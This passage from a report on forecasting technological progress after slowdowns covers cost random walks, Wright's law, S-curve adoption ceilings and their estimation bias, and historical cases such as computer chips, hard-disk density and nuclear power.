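| 5 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Drift known exactly | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Farmer and Lafond tested no window shorter than four years, because their method needs a few years to estimate K, so the one-year row extrapolates from a formula that held from 4 years to 16. With the carry-over of 0.63 between years, the one-year window's typical error ten years ahead is about 1.5 times that of the five-year window, instead of 1.9 times, but it is still clearly the worst choice. *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* (2026) found a similar result for adoption rather than cost. In its hindcasts of wind and solar power, year-on-year trends forecast worse than measures of which growth phase a technology has reached.

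The case against treating the shock as transitory is weaker. Farmer and Lafond report that the random walk forecast better on average than a trend line, especially a few years ahead, and the errors keep growing with distance, as they would if shocks were lasting. But standard statistical tests for lasting shocks are nearly useless on records of 15 or 20 years, and individual technologies can behave differently. Solar costs, for example, rose for some years before 2009, partly because materials became more expensive, and Nagy and colleagues noted that industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived. The experts were right, since Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, find that module costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990, including the expensive years.

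The hindcasts give little reason to choose between year 4.6 and year 5.1. Nobody knows a drift exactly, and a forecaster with 16 years of steady data before the bad year would predict year 4.7. Carry-over makes the forecast later: if the drift is known to be 0.5 and the carry-over is 0.63, the year after the bad one yields about 0.31 and the milestone arrives around year 5. In practice, building carry-over into the forecasts improved them by only a few percent.

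If the bad years continue, the five-year average eventually gives the same forecast as a stretch. It puts the milestone at year 6.2 after two years at 0.2, at 7.4 after three, at 8.6 after four, and at year 10 after five, when the window no longer includes any years at the old speed. A forecaster who stretches after the first bad year reaches the year-10 forecast four years sooner. That helps if the slowdown is permanent, but the hindcasts suggest that slowdowns usually aren't.

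These tests all compare a technology with its own past. They apply to the example because the forecaster had extrapolated the measured trend, so the shortfall against the forecast is also a slowdown in the technology. If the technology had improved by 0.2 a year for a decade and the forecaster had expected 0.5, the year would have been normal, and a forecast based on the record would have given year 10 from the start.

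### Production as the clock

Wright's law offers another way to read a slow year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, write it in terms of yearly changes:

change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + noise

The number ω (omega) sets how much cost falls for a given growth in experience. The model is the random walk with drift, but with time measured in doublings of cumulative production instead of years. For solar modules, ω is −0.38, which means that each doubling cuts the price by 23%. Cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, so the price fell by about 11% a year. If the doublings had come half as often, each would still have cut the price by 23%, but the price would have fallen only about half as fast, by 6% a year.

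Production figures can therefore help to explain a bad year. Suppose that the example technology's cumulative production normally doubles every year and that each doubling adds 0.5 to log performance, so that the milestone lies four doublings away. If production managed only 0.4 of a doubling in the bad year, Wright's law accounts for the whole shortfall, and the date now depends on future production:

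- if factories make up the lost output next year, the milestone stays at year 4
- if production goes back to doubling every year, it arrives at year 4.6
- if production stays at 0.4 of a doubling a year, it arrives at year 10, and the full stretch is correct

If production doubled as usual and performance still rose by only 0.2, production does not explain the shock, and the forecaster must again decide how much of it will last.

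Under Wright's law, slower production stretches the timeline by a constant factor only if cumulative production keeps growing exponentially at a lower rate. If annual output stops growing, each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before. The four doublings in the example would then take about 22 years, and a forecast based on the pace of the first would be far too early.

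Under Moore's law, by contrast, progress depends only on time, so changes in production would not matter. Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 technologies and found that Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have. They explain that cumulative production grows very smoothly because it adds up all past output, so one weak year barely changes its growth rate. If production grows by about 10% a year and that rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2 percentage points. With growth this steady, the hindcasts can hardly distinguish the two laws.

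The tests also don't establish that production causes costs to fall. Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs must cause some of the growth in production. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee in which technologies improved a great deal before anyone produced them commercially. They also cite a later study by Magee and others in which costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* argues that the level of effort in a field makes little difference to its rate of progress. If that is right, a cut in production or investment should not stretch the timeline much.

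Baumgärtner and Farmer call Moore's law and Wright's law the best statistical methods found so far for forecasting average costs, and say that nobody yet knows which is better. Solar power should eventually provide a test. At present growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. The median forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible scenarios for deployment. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

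Using Wright's law to forecast a date also requires a forecast of production. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a tested method for forecasting production, based on adoption S-curves.

### How far the results carry over

The records measure cost per unit, but the quality of a unit can change. A television set bought in 1970 was far better than one bought in 1950, so the change in price understates the progress. Some series contain prices instead of costs, and the collectors took whatever data they could find. Many of the chemical series end around 1972 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. Farmer and Lafond reasonably argue that cleaner data would make forecasts look better. When they repeated the analysis many times, each time with a random half of the technologies, the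 forecast errors grew in the same pattern.

Their choice of technologies is a bigger problem for anyone interested in slowdowns. They dropped 13 of the 66, about one in five, because the improvement was too weak or erratic to distinguish from zero. These included crude oil, maize, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A steady drift was the wrong description for this group. Excluding it made sense in a study of improving technologies, but the test used each technology's whole record, so one that improved for a while and then stalled could fail. A forecaster in the middle of a slowdown doesn't have the whole record to make this selection.

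Some of the 53 that remained had clear breaks in their trends. The model has no term for these breaks, although the hindcast errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. That conclusion is about averages, so it doesn't help a forecaster recognise a break in its first year. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were too optimistic about as often as they were too pessimistic. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though this evidence comes from fewer technologies.

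Breaking a cost into its parts can show in advance that its decline will slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for wind and solar power. The cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar plant, such as installation and permits, have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades of data. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up a growing share of the total. Wind power is therefore forecast to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and to level off at about $35 in the long run. Neither a lower drift nor a constant stretch reproduces this bottleneck lag, because the decline keeps slowing until it stops.

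The records also include no technology that improved as fast as an AI time horizon that doubles every four months, which gains about 2.1 a year on the logarithmic scale. DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53, gained 0.84. The link between speed and volatility would suggest very erratic progress at the AI rate, but that means extending a straight line to two and a half times the highest speed in the data. The result is at best a reason for caution about measurements over short periods.

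Most of this work comes from the Institute for New Economic Thinking at the University of Oxford. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of the institute's models and sets out a research agenda. A new programme there will study how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve.

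## Growth curves with a ceiling

The cost of a technology can keep falling for decades, but its adoption has to level off because there are only so many buyers for a product or worthwhile routes for a railway. When adoption slows, the ceiling may be near, and in that case no stretch of the old forecast will give the right dates. Yet adoption records also contain the best evidence for time stretches.

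### One curve for 120 technologies

For their August 2026 study of adoption, Wagenvoort and colleagues collected 1,362 records and kept 120 technologies that had matured, from canals to mobile phones. The full account is a chapter of Wagenvoort's doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026). The team described each record with the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, a formula from biology:

dY/dt = k·Y·[1 − (Y/L)^β]

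Here Y is the level of adoption, L is the ceiling and k is the starting growth rate. The bracket is the damping term, and its exponent β (beta) sets how early the ceiling starts to slow growth. The solution is

Y(t) = L / [1 + exp(−βk(t − t0))]^(1/β)

where t0 fixes the curve's position on the calendar.

With β = 1 this is the logistic curve, which rises fastest at half its ceiling. The team found that a β of about 2/3 fit the whole collection better. The fastest rise then comes at 46% of the ceiling, and the curve takes longer to level off than it took to get going.

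Each technology has its own L, t0 and k. A larger L makes the curve taller, a later t0 delays it by a fixed amount, and a smaller k stretches it in time. The team removed these differences by rescaling every record to the same height, starting point and speed. The 120 records then fell close to a single curve, which accounts for 93% of the variance.

That percentage makes the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because any collection of S-shaped records would look fairly alike after three adjustments to each. The team therefore also let β differ between technologies. The estimates varied no more than would be expected from short, noisy records if every technology had the same β.

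The curve also did well when tested on past data. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its ceiling were typically within a factor of two of the true level, in some cases up to a century ahead. Forecasts from later starting points were more accurate. Near the ceiling, though, a factor of two is the difference between every household owning something and only half of them owning it. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough early data for the 5% test, and the value of β came from the complete records, so the forecasts partly relied on later data. The team also had to widen its probability ranges because actual values fell outside them too often.

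Technologies can take very different amounts of time to move along the same growth curve. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, fitted logistic curves to 1,750 national records of 112 technologies. At the median speed, a technology took 27.5 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. In their trend, this time falls from 44 years for technologies that came to market in 1743 to 7.2 years for those that did so in 2011. Smaller, cheaper and simpler technologies spread faster, but no combination of technology and country characteristics explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. A forecaster who assumes that technologies follow the same curve still has to measure how fast a particular technology is moving along it.

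### What the common curve leaves open

The growth curves of different technologies, then, are roughly stretched copies of one another. This doesn't mean that a technology that slows down midway will still reach its old ceiling, only later. Children's height curves also look much alike after adjusting for adult height and the age of puberty. But a child who stops growing during a long illness may catch up or end up shorter, and we can't tell which from other children's curves.

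The ceiling in each fit is the level at which the technology stopped growing. Suppose a product was heading for 80% of households, but competition from a rival gradually slowed its growth and it levelled off at 30%. The fitted ceiling is then 30%, and the product's data may match the common curve as well as any other product's. We therefore can't tell from a good match whether the slowdown lowered the ceiling.

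The match is also mild evidence against lasting stretches within one technology's lifetime. If many technologies had dropped to half speed partway and stayed there, the later parts of their records would be stretched to twice the length, and the records would not line up with the rest. The team's model has no term for such a change. Its k is constant, and a random shock pushes a technology off its curve only for that year and the next. In the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for costs, by contrast, the effect of a shock is permanent.

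Growth in real technologies is probably less regular than in the model. In the hindcasts from 5%, errors beyond about 15% of the ceiling were larger than the model's random shocks would produce, so some slowdowns may last longer than the model allows.

The sample is also limited to technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceilings, and the team cut off the years in which a technology was in decline. Someone watching a young technology slow down can't know whether it will ever get that far. They also can't know when it is at 5% of its ceiling, which the team could work out only afterwards. The researchers acknowledge that the sample leans towards successes, though a less strictly filtered set of 154 technologies gave similar results.

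Older work reached a different conclusion about the curve's shape. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) used data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years, and found that adoption doesn't follow a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use a technology as well as how many have it. This doesn't refute the newer result, since a curve with β of 2/3 isn't logistic either, but it suggests that the shape depends on what researchers count.

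All of these records measure use, not capability. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) treats the two separately, because adoption slows as the market fills up, while the product can keep improving. Phones, for example, kept getting faster in countries where almost every adult already had one. The common curve is therefore evidence about how quickly people might adopt AI systems, but only an analogy for how quickly those systems become more capable.

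### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

A forecaster who sees growth slow wants to know how far away the ceiling is. Under either S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls as adoption rises, but only slightly at first. The table shows how much of the starting rate remains.

| Share of ceiling reached | Logistic curve | Common curve (β = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% |
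| 25% | 75% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 37% |
| 75% | 25% | 17% |

A technology that starts out growing at 30% a year and follows a logistic curve is still growing at 28.5% when it reaches a twentieth of its ceiling. Ordinary year-to-year variation easily hides a change that small.

Sandberg and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling and only then starts to slow. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 that start together are identical until they reach 0.5. Below that level, a forecaster could not tell which ceiling applies, even with unlimited perfect measurements.

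Something similar can happen without such an artificial rule. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The epidemics differed in immunity levels and incubation periods, yet their case counts matched for 18 days before diverging sharply. Sales of new products might do the same, since the first buyers are enthusiasts whose purchases may reveal little about everyone else.

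A forecaster who assumes that the curve is logistic can calculate its ceiling from three exact measurements. But the answer depends on that assumption, and Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". Real measurements are also noisy. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) tested this with artificial data from a known logistic curve. Even with the right formula, data from the early and middle parts of the curve left an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

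Early data give a much better estimate of the growth rate than of the ceiling. In a study that Sandberg and colleagues cite, measurements before the turning point (the moment of fastest growth) determined the growth rate but not the ceiling, and measurements after it did the reverse. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), however, argues that when one technology replaces another, nobody can determine even the timescale until the new technology has passed half the market. Wagenvoort's simulations suggest otherwise, at least when the data are not too noisy.

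### Fitted ceilings come out too low

Early estimates of the ceiling are usually too low. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic as it spread. Each fit put the turning point close to the date of the forecast, so the estimated date kept getting later until the real turning point arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling likewise tend towards twice the current level, because a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its level at the turning point. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating such an estimate as a lower limit, unless there is reason to think that growth starts slowing very early.

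Wagenvoort measured the bias by simulating 10,000 logistic curves with known ceilings, each with 50 yearly data points and moderate noise. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 of its true value, or eight times the current level instead of 20. The bias persisted until the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. It also appeared with other kinds of noise and with a differently shaped S-curve.

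In the same test, the usual fitting method, least squares on the raw levels, had a smaller median bias but was very unstable. Its median estimate was 0.7 times the true ceiling, and the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

The bias arises because, over a short record, a curve with a low ceiling and fast initial growth looks almost the same as one with a high ceiling and slower initial growth. The resulting forecasts are good for a while and then fall far below the true curve. In Wagenvoort's example, they tracked the true curve until it reached about 20% of its ceiling.

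Wagenvoort proposes a correction that uses the more reliable estimates of growth and noise:

1. Fit an S-curve to the record, and keep the estimated growth rate and noise.
2. Simulate many curves with that growth rate, that noise and a known ceiling, and cut them off at different stages.
3. Fit each shortened curve in the same way, and work out how far its estimated ceiling falls short on average at each stage.
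4. Find the stage that best matches the real record, using the estimated time left until the turning point, and divide the original estimate by the typical shortfall.

If fits at the matching stage give, on average, 0.4 of the true ceiling, for example, the forecaster divides the estimate by 0.4. In simulations at 5% of the ceiling, this correction brought the median estimate close to the true value, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times that value.

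The correction is harder to apply to real data. It worked less well when Wagenvoort doubled the noise, and the noise in the solar record is about five times the level in the main simulations. The electric-car record has only 15 yearly points. Applied to both records, the method put solar capacity in 2030 at almost five times its 2024 level, and electric cars at about 70% of new sales. Wagenvoort presents these results as illustrations, and nobody has yet tested the correction on a large set of historical technologies whose ceilings are known.

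### Ceilings that did not hold

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. His reasoning was sensible, since oil is finite and what remains gets more expensive to extract. US production did peak in 1970. World production did not peak by 2000, and it has kept rising while later forecasters have kept predicting an imminent peak. Sandberg and colleagues, who collected these forecasts, note that not all of them came from fitted S-curves.

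The American case shows that a ceiling can be right for conventional oil and still mislead about oil production as a whole. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to the total amount of US oil extracted by conventional methods. The data cover 85% of the curve, and the estimated ceiling is uncertain by only 2.8% either way. But the fit leaves out oil from newer methods such as hydraulic fracturing, which have carried total US production well past its 1970 peak.

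Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic failed much faster. One paper published in July 2020 predicted a peak that October and 14 million infections in all. By September 2021, when Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that. They blame this partly on poor government responses and on later waves that the models left out, and partly on the usual bias towards predicting the turning point too early.

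Wagenvoort cites reviews which found that energy scenarios often underestimated solar deployment by a factor of 10 to 20, and that the International Energy Agency (IEA) repeatedly underestimated both solar and wind. Biased curve-fitting may explain some of this, but many scenarios come from economic models in which the modellers set a minimum cost or a maximum rate of growth. These limits flatten the projected curve just as a ceiling in the data would, so the two are easy to confuse.

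The errors don't all go in the same direction. One early logistic model of how energy sources replace each other predicted that oil would almost disappear from the United Kingdom's energy supply by 2000, but oil still provides nearly 30% of it.

### Solar and wind power today

Wagenvoort and colleagues applied the common curve to solar and wind power, both of which are still growing. They estimate that solar power is at 0.3 to 14% of its eventual ceiling, with a median of 2.2%, and wind power at 12 to 63%, with a median of 43%. Each now supplies around 2 petawatt-hours (PWh) a year, so the difference between the estimates comes almost entirely from how the two have grown.

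Solar growth is still almost indistinguishable from a noisy exponential, so the data rule out a ceiling very close to the present level but not a very distant one. Wind growth appears to have started slowing, so the data contain some information about where it will level off. In the August 2026 paper, the 90% range for wind in 2050 is 4 to 17 PWh a year. For solar it is 18 to 290 PWh, a 16-fold range, with a median of about 85 PWh.

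The method uses only the record of past adoption, so it does not account for cost, competition or how much energy people need. The median solar forecast for 2050 is about equal to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The highest ceiling in the estimate, which would put solar at 0.3% of its ceiling now, is several times that amount. Energy demand has grown by only about 2% a year since 1960, which is a good reason from outside the data to doubt the highest values, and no comparable reason exists to prefer the lowest ones.

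A forecaster who can't estimate a ceiling can still work out how high it would have to be for a milestone to be reached on time. The team did this for the IEA's net-zero scenario, in which solar capacity rises from about 2.2 terawatts in 2024 to 5.5 in 2030 and 24.2 in 2050. For each of a series of fixed ceilings, they fitted the rest of the curve and calculated the probability of reaching each target by its date. The scenario is unlikely if the ceiling is below 25 terawatts, and solar reaches the targets early if it is higher. The historical record suggests 25 terawatts is at the low end of the plausible ceilings.

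### When saturation is the better reading

Suppose that a technology used to double every two years and that its percentage growth rate has fallen to 0.65 of what it was. If the cause is saturation on a logistic curve, the technology has reached 35% of its ceiling. On the common curve with β = 2/3, it has reached only 21%. A single measurement of the growth rate can't distinguish either case from a time stretch, but the growth rates they predict diverge as the technology grows.

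| Reading of the slowdown | Time to the next doubling | Growth rate after it, relative to the original | Highest level possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay, now over | 2.0 years | 1.00 | No limit |
| Time stretch | 3.1 years | 0.65 | No limit |
| Saturation, common curve | 3.6 years | 0.44 | 4.8 times the present level |
| Saturation, logistic curve | 4.2 years | 0.30 | 2.9 times the present level |

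Saturation therefore requires a growth rate that keeps falling as the level rises, while a rate that drops once and then holds steady fits a stretch better. In this example the forecaster needs about three or four years of data to tell which is happening, and longer if the data are noisy. The test also requires that the technology's own growth has slowed, since falling short of someone's forecast is not evidence of a ceiling.

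Even a steadily falling rate can have another cause. Something outside the technology, such as rising interest rates or waning public interest, may be slowing it more each year. Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet (2026), in *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics*, allow for outside influences in a study of home solar panels in Catalonia. Their model multiplies the speed of adoption by a factor that can change over time:

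dn/dt = χ(t)·ω(n)·(N − n)

Here n is the number of installations, N is the ceiling, ω(n) is the rate at which the remaining households adopt, and χ(t) (chi) represents outside influences. If χ falls to 0.65 and stays there, the rest of the curve is an exact time stretch, and adoption still reaches N. This follows from the formula's assumption that outside influences change the speed of adoption but never the ceiling.

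In the Catalan data, new installations peaked around the start of 2023 and then fell. A logistic fit puts the turning point at the end of January 2023 and the ceiling at 118,600 homes. By May 2024 there were 102,858 home installations, 87% of the ceiling. Callau-Boix and colleagues report about 94% because they compare the ceiling for homes with a count that includes businesses. These data are much better evidence of saturation than a slower growth rate alone, because they extend past the peak in yearly additions. The researchers say that good estimates are possible only with such data.

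The question is still open. The researchers estimated the ceiling first and then calculated χ from whatever the logistic curve failed to explain, so a lasting fall in χ after 2022 would have shown up as a lower ceiling. They also found that public perception, measured by online searches for electricity prices and a "solar tax", influenced adoption more than regulations or economic conditions did, and those searches can rise again. And 118,600 homes is few for a region of about eight million people, even though many of them live in flats.

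An independent reason for the ceiling helps to settle such cases. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a disease can't infect more people than there are, and that knowledge of how it spreads may lower the limit further. The number of households similarly limits sales of a product that each household buys once. But adoption may stop well short of such a limit. A rule of thumb from COVID-19 research is that forecasts become reliable once the curve passes a third of its ceiling. This rule is little use without outside knowledge of the ceiling, because a forecaster who underestimates it will think the curve has passed that point before it has.

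Forecasters can also test a ceiling by refitting the curve as new data arrive. If the estimated ceiling keeps rising and the turning point keeps moving later with each new year, the fit is tracking the latest data, as it did in the simulated epidemic, and the ceiling is not yet credible. If both estimates hold steady for several years while yearly additions fall, saturation becomes the better explanation. Different S-curves should also give roughly the same ceiling. The same checks apply to S-curves fitted to AI measurements.

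A forecast also depends on what is counted. Total US oil production combines one curve for conventional wells with another for newer methods, and Wagenvoort shows that the sum of two S-curves need not be an S-curve. When Wagenvoort and colleagues averaged technologies that grew at different speeds and times, the average looked like a Gompertz curve, an S-curve whose percentage growth rate falls from the start, even though the individual technologies at first grew almost exponentially. A falling growth rate in a combined index is therefore weak evidence that any of its components is near a ceiling.

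Finally, the ceiling can move. An energy source that has taken its full share of the market keeps growing as fast as the market does, at about 2% a year on recent trends. Its growth rate therefore settles at that level instead of falling to zero. Growth in this last stage looks like a steady trend again, but its rate could not have been predicted from the technology's early growth.

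## Technologies and trends that slowed down

Older slowdowns let us test whether stretching a forecast is right, because we now have the data that forecasters lacked when growth slowed. For computer chips, hard disks, nuclear power and world population, we can fit a stretch as a forecaster might have done at the time and compare it with what followed.

### Computer chips

Until the mid-2000s, each generation of chips was both denser and faster than the last. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 why this was possible. If engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its old length and width and lower its voltage by the same factor, it takes up half the area. The energy per switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance times the square of its voltage. Capacitance falls to 0.7 times its old value and the square of the voltage to about 0.5, so each switch uses about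 0.35 times as much energy. The smaller transistor also switches 1.4 times as often, so it uses about half as much power. Twice as many transistors can therefore fit in the same area without giving off more heat.

This rule, called Dennard scaling, failed because the voltage could not keep falling. Near one volt, transistors leak too much current while switched off. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks and speeds up, the heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation.

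Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, slowed the most. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 25 megahertz in 1989 and at 3.8 gigahertz in November 2004, a doubling about every 2.2 years. Growth had already slowed by then, since the top speed had risen only 24% in two years instead of the usual 90%. Stretching the old trend to match that slowdown means running it at about a third of its former pace, which gives 31 gigahertz by 2024. Intel's fastest desktop chip that year peaked at 6.2 gigahertz. Clock speed also fell short of Intel's forecast that the Pentium 4 design, launched in 2000, would eventually reach 10 gigahertz. Heat had limited clock speed, and a time stretch doesn't allow for such a limit because it only delays growth.

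Transistor counts kept rising. Between Intel's 486 chip of 1989 and its 2004 version of the Pentium 4, transistors per square millimetre doubled about every two years. As a rough comparison for later years, Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 222 million transistors in 2004 and 76 billion in 2022, on about twice the area, so density doubled about every two and a half years. In 2015 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, described the company's cadence as "closer to two and a half years than two". For density across the industry, a time stretch works well, with progress at 0.8 times the earlier pace.

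A simple time stretch worked badly for Intel itself. Intel had introduced its latest generation of chip technology in 2014, so stretching the trend in 2015 to two and a half years per doubling put the next generation in early 2017. Intel shipped it in volume only in 2019, by which time the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had taken the lead. Part of the delay came from Intel's attempt to pack in 2.7 times as many transistors, instead of twice as many, to make up for the longer waits. At two and a half years per doubling, that increase would take about three and a half years, but Intel took nearly five.

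The speed of an ordinary program depends on clock speed and transistors. After 2004 chipmakers used many of the extra transistors for additional processor cores, which help only with work that programmers can divide up. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* reports that single-program speed grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3.5% until 2018. In logarithmic terms, growth slowed to 0.49 times the first period's rate, then 0.27, then 0.08. Because this bottleneck lag worsened, a time stretch fitted to any of the first three periods would have been too optimistic about the next.

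### Hard disks

A hard disk stores bits as tiny magnetised patches, and the industry measures progress by areal density, the number of bits per square inch. Growth in density had slowed once before and recovered. According to StorageNewsletter, density grew by about 50% a year from IBM's first disk in 1956 until 1971, then by about 25% a year for the next 20 years. A more sensitive kind of read head, along with better disks and electronics, then raised growth to 60% a year. A time stretch fitted in the mid-1970s would have assumed progress at about 0.55 times the earlier pace, which would have been about right for 15 years and then far too slow.

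The next slowdown came around 2010. Fontana (2012) reported in *Memory Landscape for TAPE, HDD, NAND Flash*, an IBM presentation, that density had typically grown 40% a year until then and about 20% a year afterwards. It rose from 380 gigabits per square inch in 2008 to 530 in 2009, then only to 635 and 750 in the next two years. Fontana attributed the slowdown mainly to the size of the bits. Ordinary heat can flip very small magnetic grains. Grains of a material that resists flipping hold their direction, but they are also harder for the write head to change. The industry planned to solve this with heat-assisted recording, in which a laser briefly warms each spot as the head writes to it.

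Forecasters made different assumptions about how disk density would grow. The Register (2009) reported that a planning chief at Hitachi, a disk maker, expected density to rise from 400 gigabits to 2,400 by 2013 or 2014, which meant growth at the old rate or better. By 2012 the slowdown was plain, and Advanced Television's *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016* reported that the market researchers IHS forecast growth of 19% a year. This forecast amounted to a time stretch, with progress at about half the old pace. In 2014 an industry consortium published a roadmap that assumed growth would recover, and Computerworld reported its target as up to 10,000 gigabits by 2025. According to KitGuru, the roadmap assumed that heat-assisted drives would arrive in large numbers by 2017 and raise growth from about 15% a year to 30%.

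The 2014 outcomes below come from the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq in*. Those for later years come from two IBM presentations by Lauhoff and Shahidi, both titled *Data Storage Trends* (2025 and 2026).

| Forecast | Density forecast (gigabits per square inch) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi, 2009 | 2,400 by 2013 or 2014 | About 1,000 in 2014 |
| IHS, 2012 | 1,800 by 2016 | About 1,800 in 2024 |
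| Industry roadmap, 2014 | Up to 10,000 by 2025 | About 2,130 in 2025 |

The stretched forecast of 2012 allowed five years for a rise that took 13. Lauhoff and Shahidi put the average growth of disk density from 2012 to 2025 at 8.5% a year, a pace of 0.24 relative to the old 40%. (A label on one of their charts gives about 11%, as does *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, which counts from about 2010.) A stretch with a pace of 0.24 describes the years since 2012 reasonably well, but the pace measurable in 2012 was 0.54. Applied over the 14 years from 2011, that pace gives a density of about 9,600 gigabits, four and a half times too high.

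The consortium had treated the slowdown as a fixed delay, expecting faster growth to return when the new technology shipped. Better read heads had sped up growth in the 1990s, which gave some reason to expect this, but the delay kept growing. DSHR's Blog (2018) pointed out that a chart from 2008 had heat-assisted drives taking over in 2009, and that in 2016 Seagate, another disk maker, still planned to ship them "next year". Seagate has shipped them in quantity only since early 2025. The forecast date for a 100-terabyte drive also slipped, from 2025 in the 2014 roadmap to 2037 in a later roadmap from the engineering association IEEE, described in Tom's Hardware's *60TB hard drives arriving in 2028 according to industry roadmap*.

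Growth in disk density may regain some of its lost speed. Density rose by about 18% between 2024 and 2025, and disks met the IEEE roadmap's 2025 target of 2,000 gigabits per square inch. The target for 2028 is over 4,000, which needs growth of at least 23% a year. A single year's growth, fast or slow, is a weak basis for a forecast. Even if 40% growth resumed immediately, disks would remain about ten years behind the old trend, because the growth of the past 13 years would have taken three years at the old rate.

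The lower rate upset plans that depended on cheap storage. DSHR's Blog (2016) describes a 30-year period in which the cost of storing a byte on disk fell by 30 to 40% a year. In The Register (2014), the blog's author, David Rosenthal, recalls a common belief that anyone who could afford to store data for a few years could afford to store it forever. Suppose that storing an archive costs £100 this year and the price falls by 35% a year. The total cost for all time is then 100/0.35, or about £290. Since 2012 the cost per bit has fallen by only 13% a year, and at that rate the total is about £770. (Costs fell faster than density rose partly because makers put more platters into each drive.)

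Fontana also covered two rival technologies, flash memory and magnetic tape. Density growth in flash, the storage in phones, had slowed from 40% a year to about 20% as well, and Fontana treated 20% as a minimum from then on. Flash density has since grown by about 31% a year, because manufacturers stacked the memory cells in layers and stored several bits in each. Fontana expected tape density to grow by at least 40% a year, but it has grown by 19% on Lauhoff and Shahidi's latest figures. By 2012, flash and disks had shown the same earlier rate and the same slowdown, so no time stretch based on those figures could have fit the later growth of both.

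Many people judge disks against Kryder's law, named after Mark Kryder of Seagate. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) gives the law as a 1,000-fold rise in density every 10.5 years, or a doubling about every 13 months. In the paper's own record of magnetic storage, performance doubled every 28 months on average. Anyone who judged disks by the law would therefore have measured about 0.46 of the expected pace over the whole record, whether or not growth had slowed. Growth did slow after 2010, but that explains only part of the shortfall against the law, which describes the fastest years.

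### Nuclear power

Nuclear and solar power are about the same age. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells powered a satellite two years later. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants rose two- or threefold. For several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

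A time stretch can't describe a cost that rises when it was forecast to fall. A positive pace multiplier can slow the decline, but only a negative one would turn it into an increase. A forecaster who treated every overrun as a delay would have kept expecting costs to start falling.

Adoption of nuclear power began more like an ordinary growth curve. By the International Atomic Energy Agency's count, the world's nuclear capacity was about 18 gigawatts in 1970, 133 in 1980 and 318 in 1990. It doubled every 3.4 years in the first decade and every 8 years in the second, so growth slowed to 0.43 times its earlier pace. A time stretch that continued the 1970s trend at this slower pace after 1990 would predict about 760 gigawatts in 2000 and 4,300 in 2020. The actual figures were about 350 and 390.

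Reactors take many years to build, so the plants that opened in the 1980s reflected decisions from the 1970s. A forecaster who looked at orders would have seen the slowdown much earlier than one who looked at openings. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978 and ordered none for about the next 30 years. The US Atomic Energy Commission had expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had 104.

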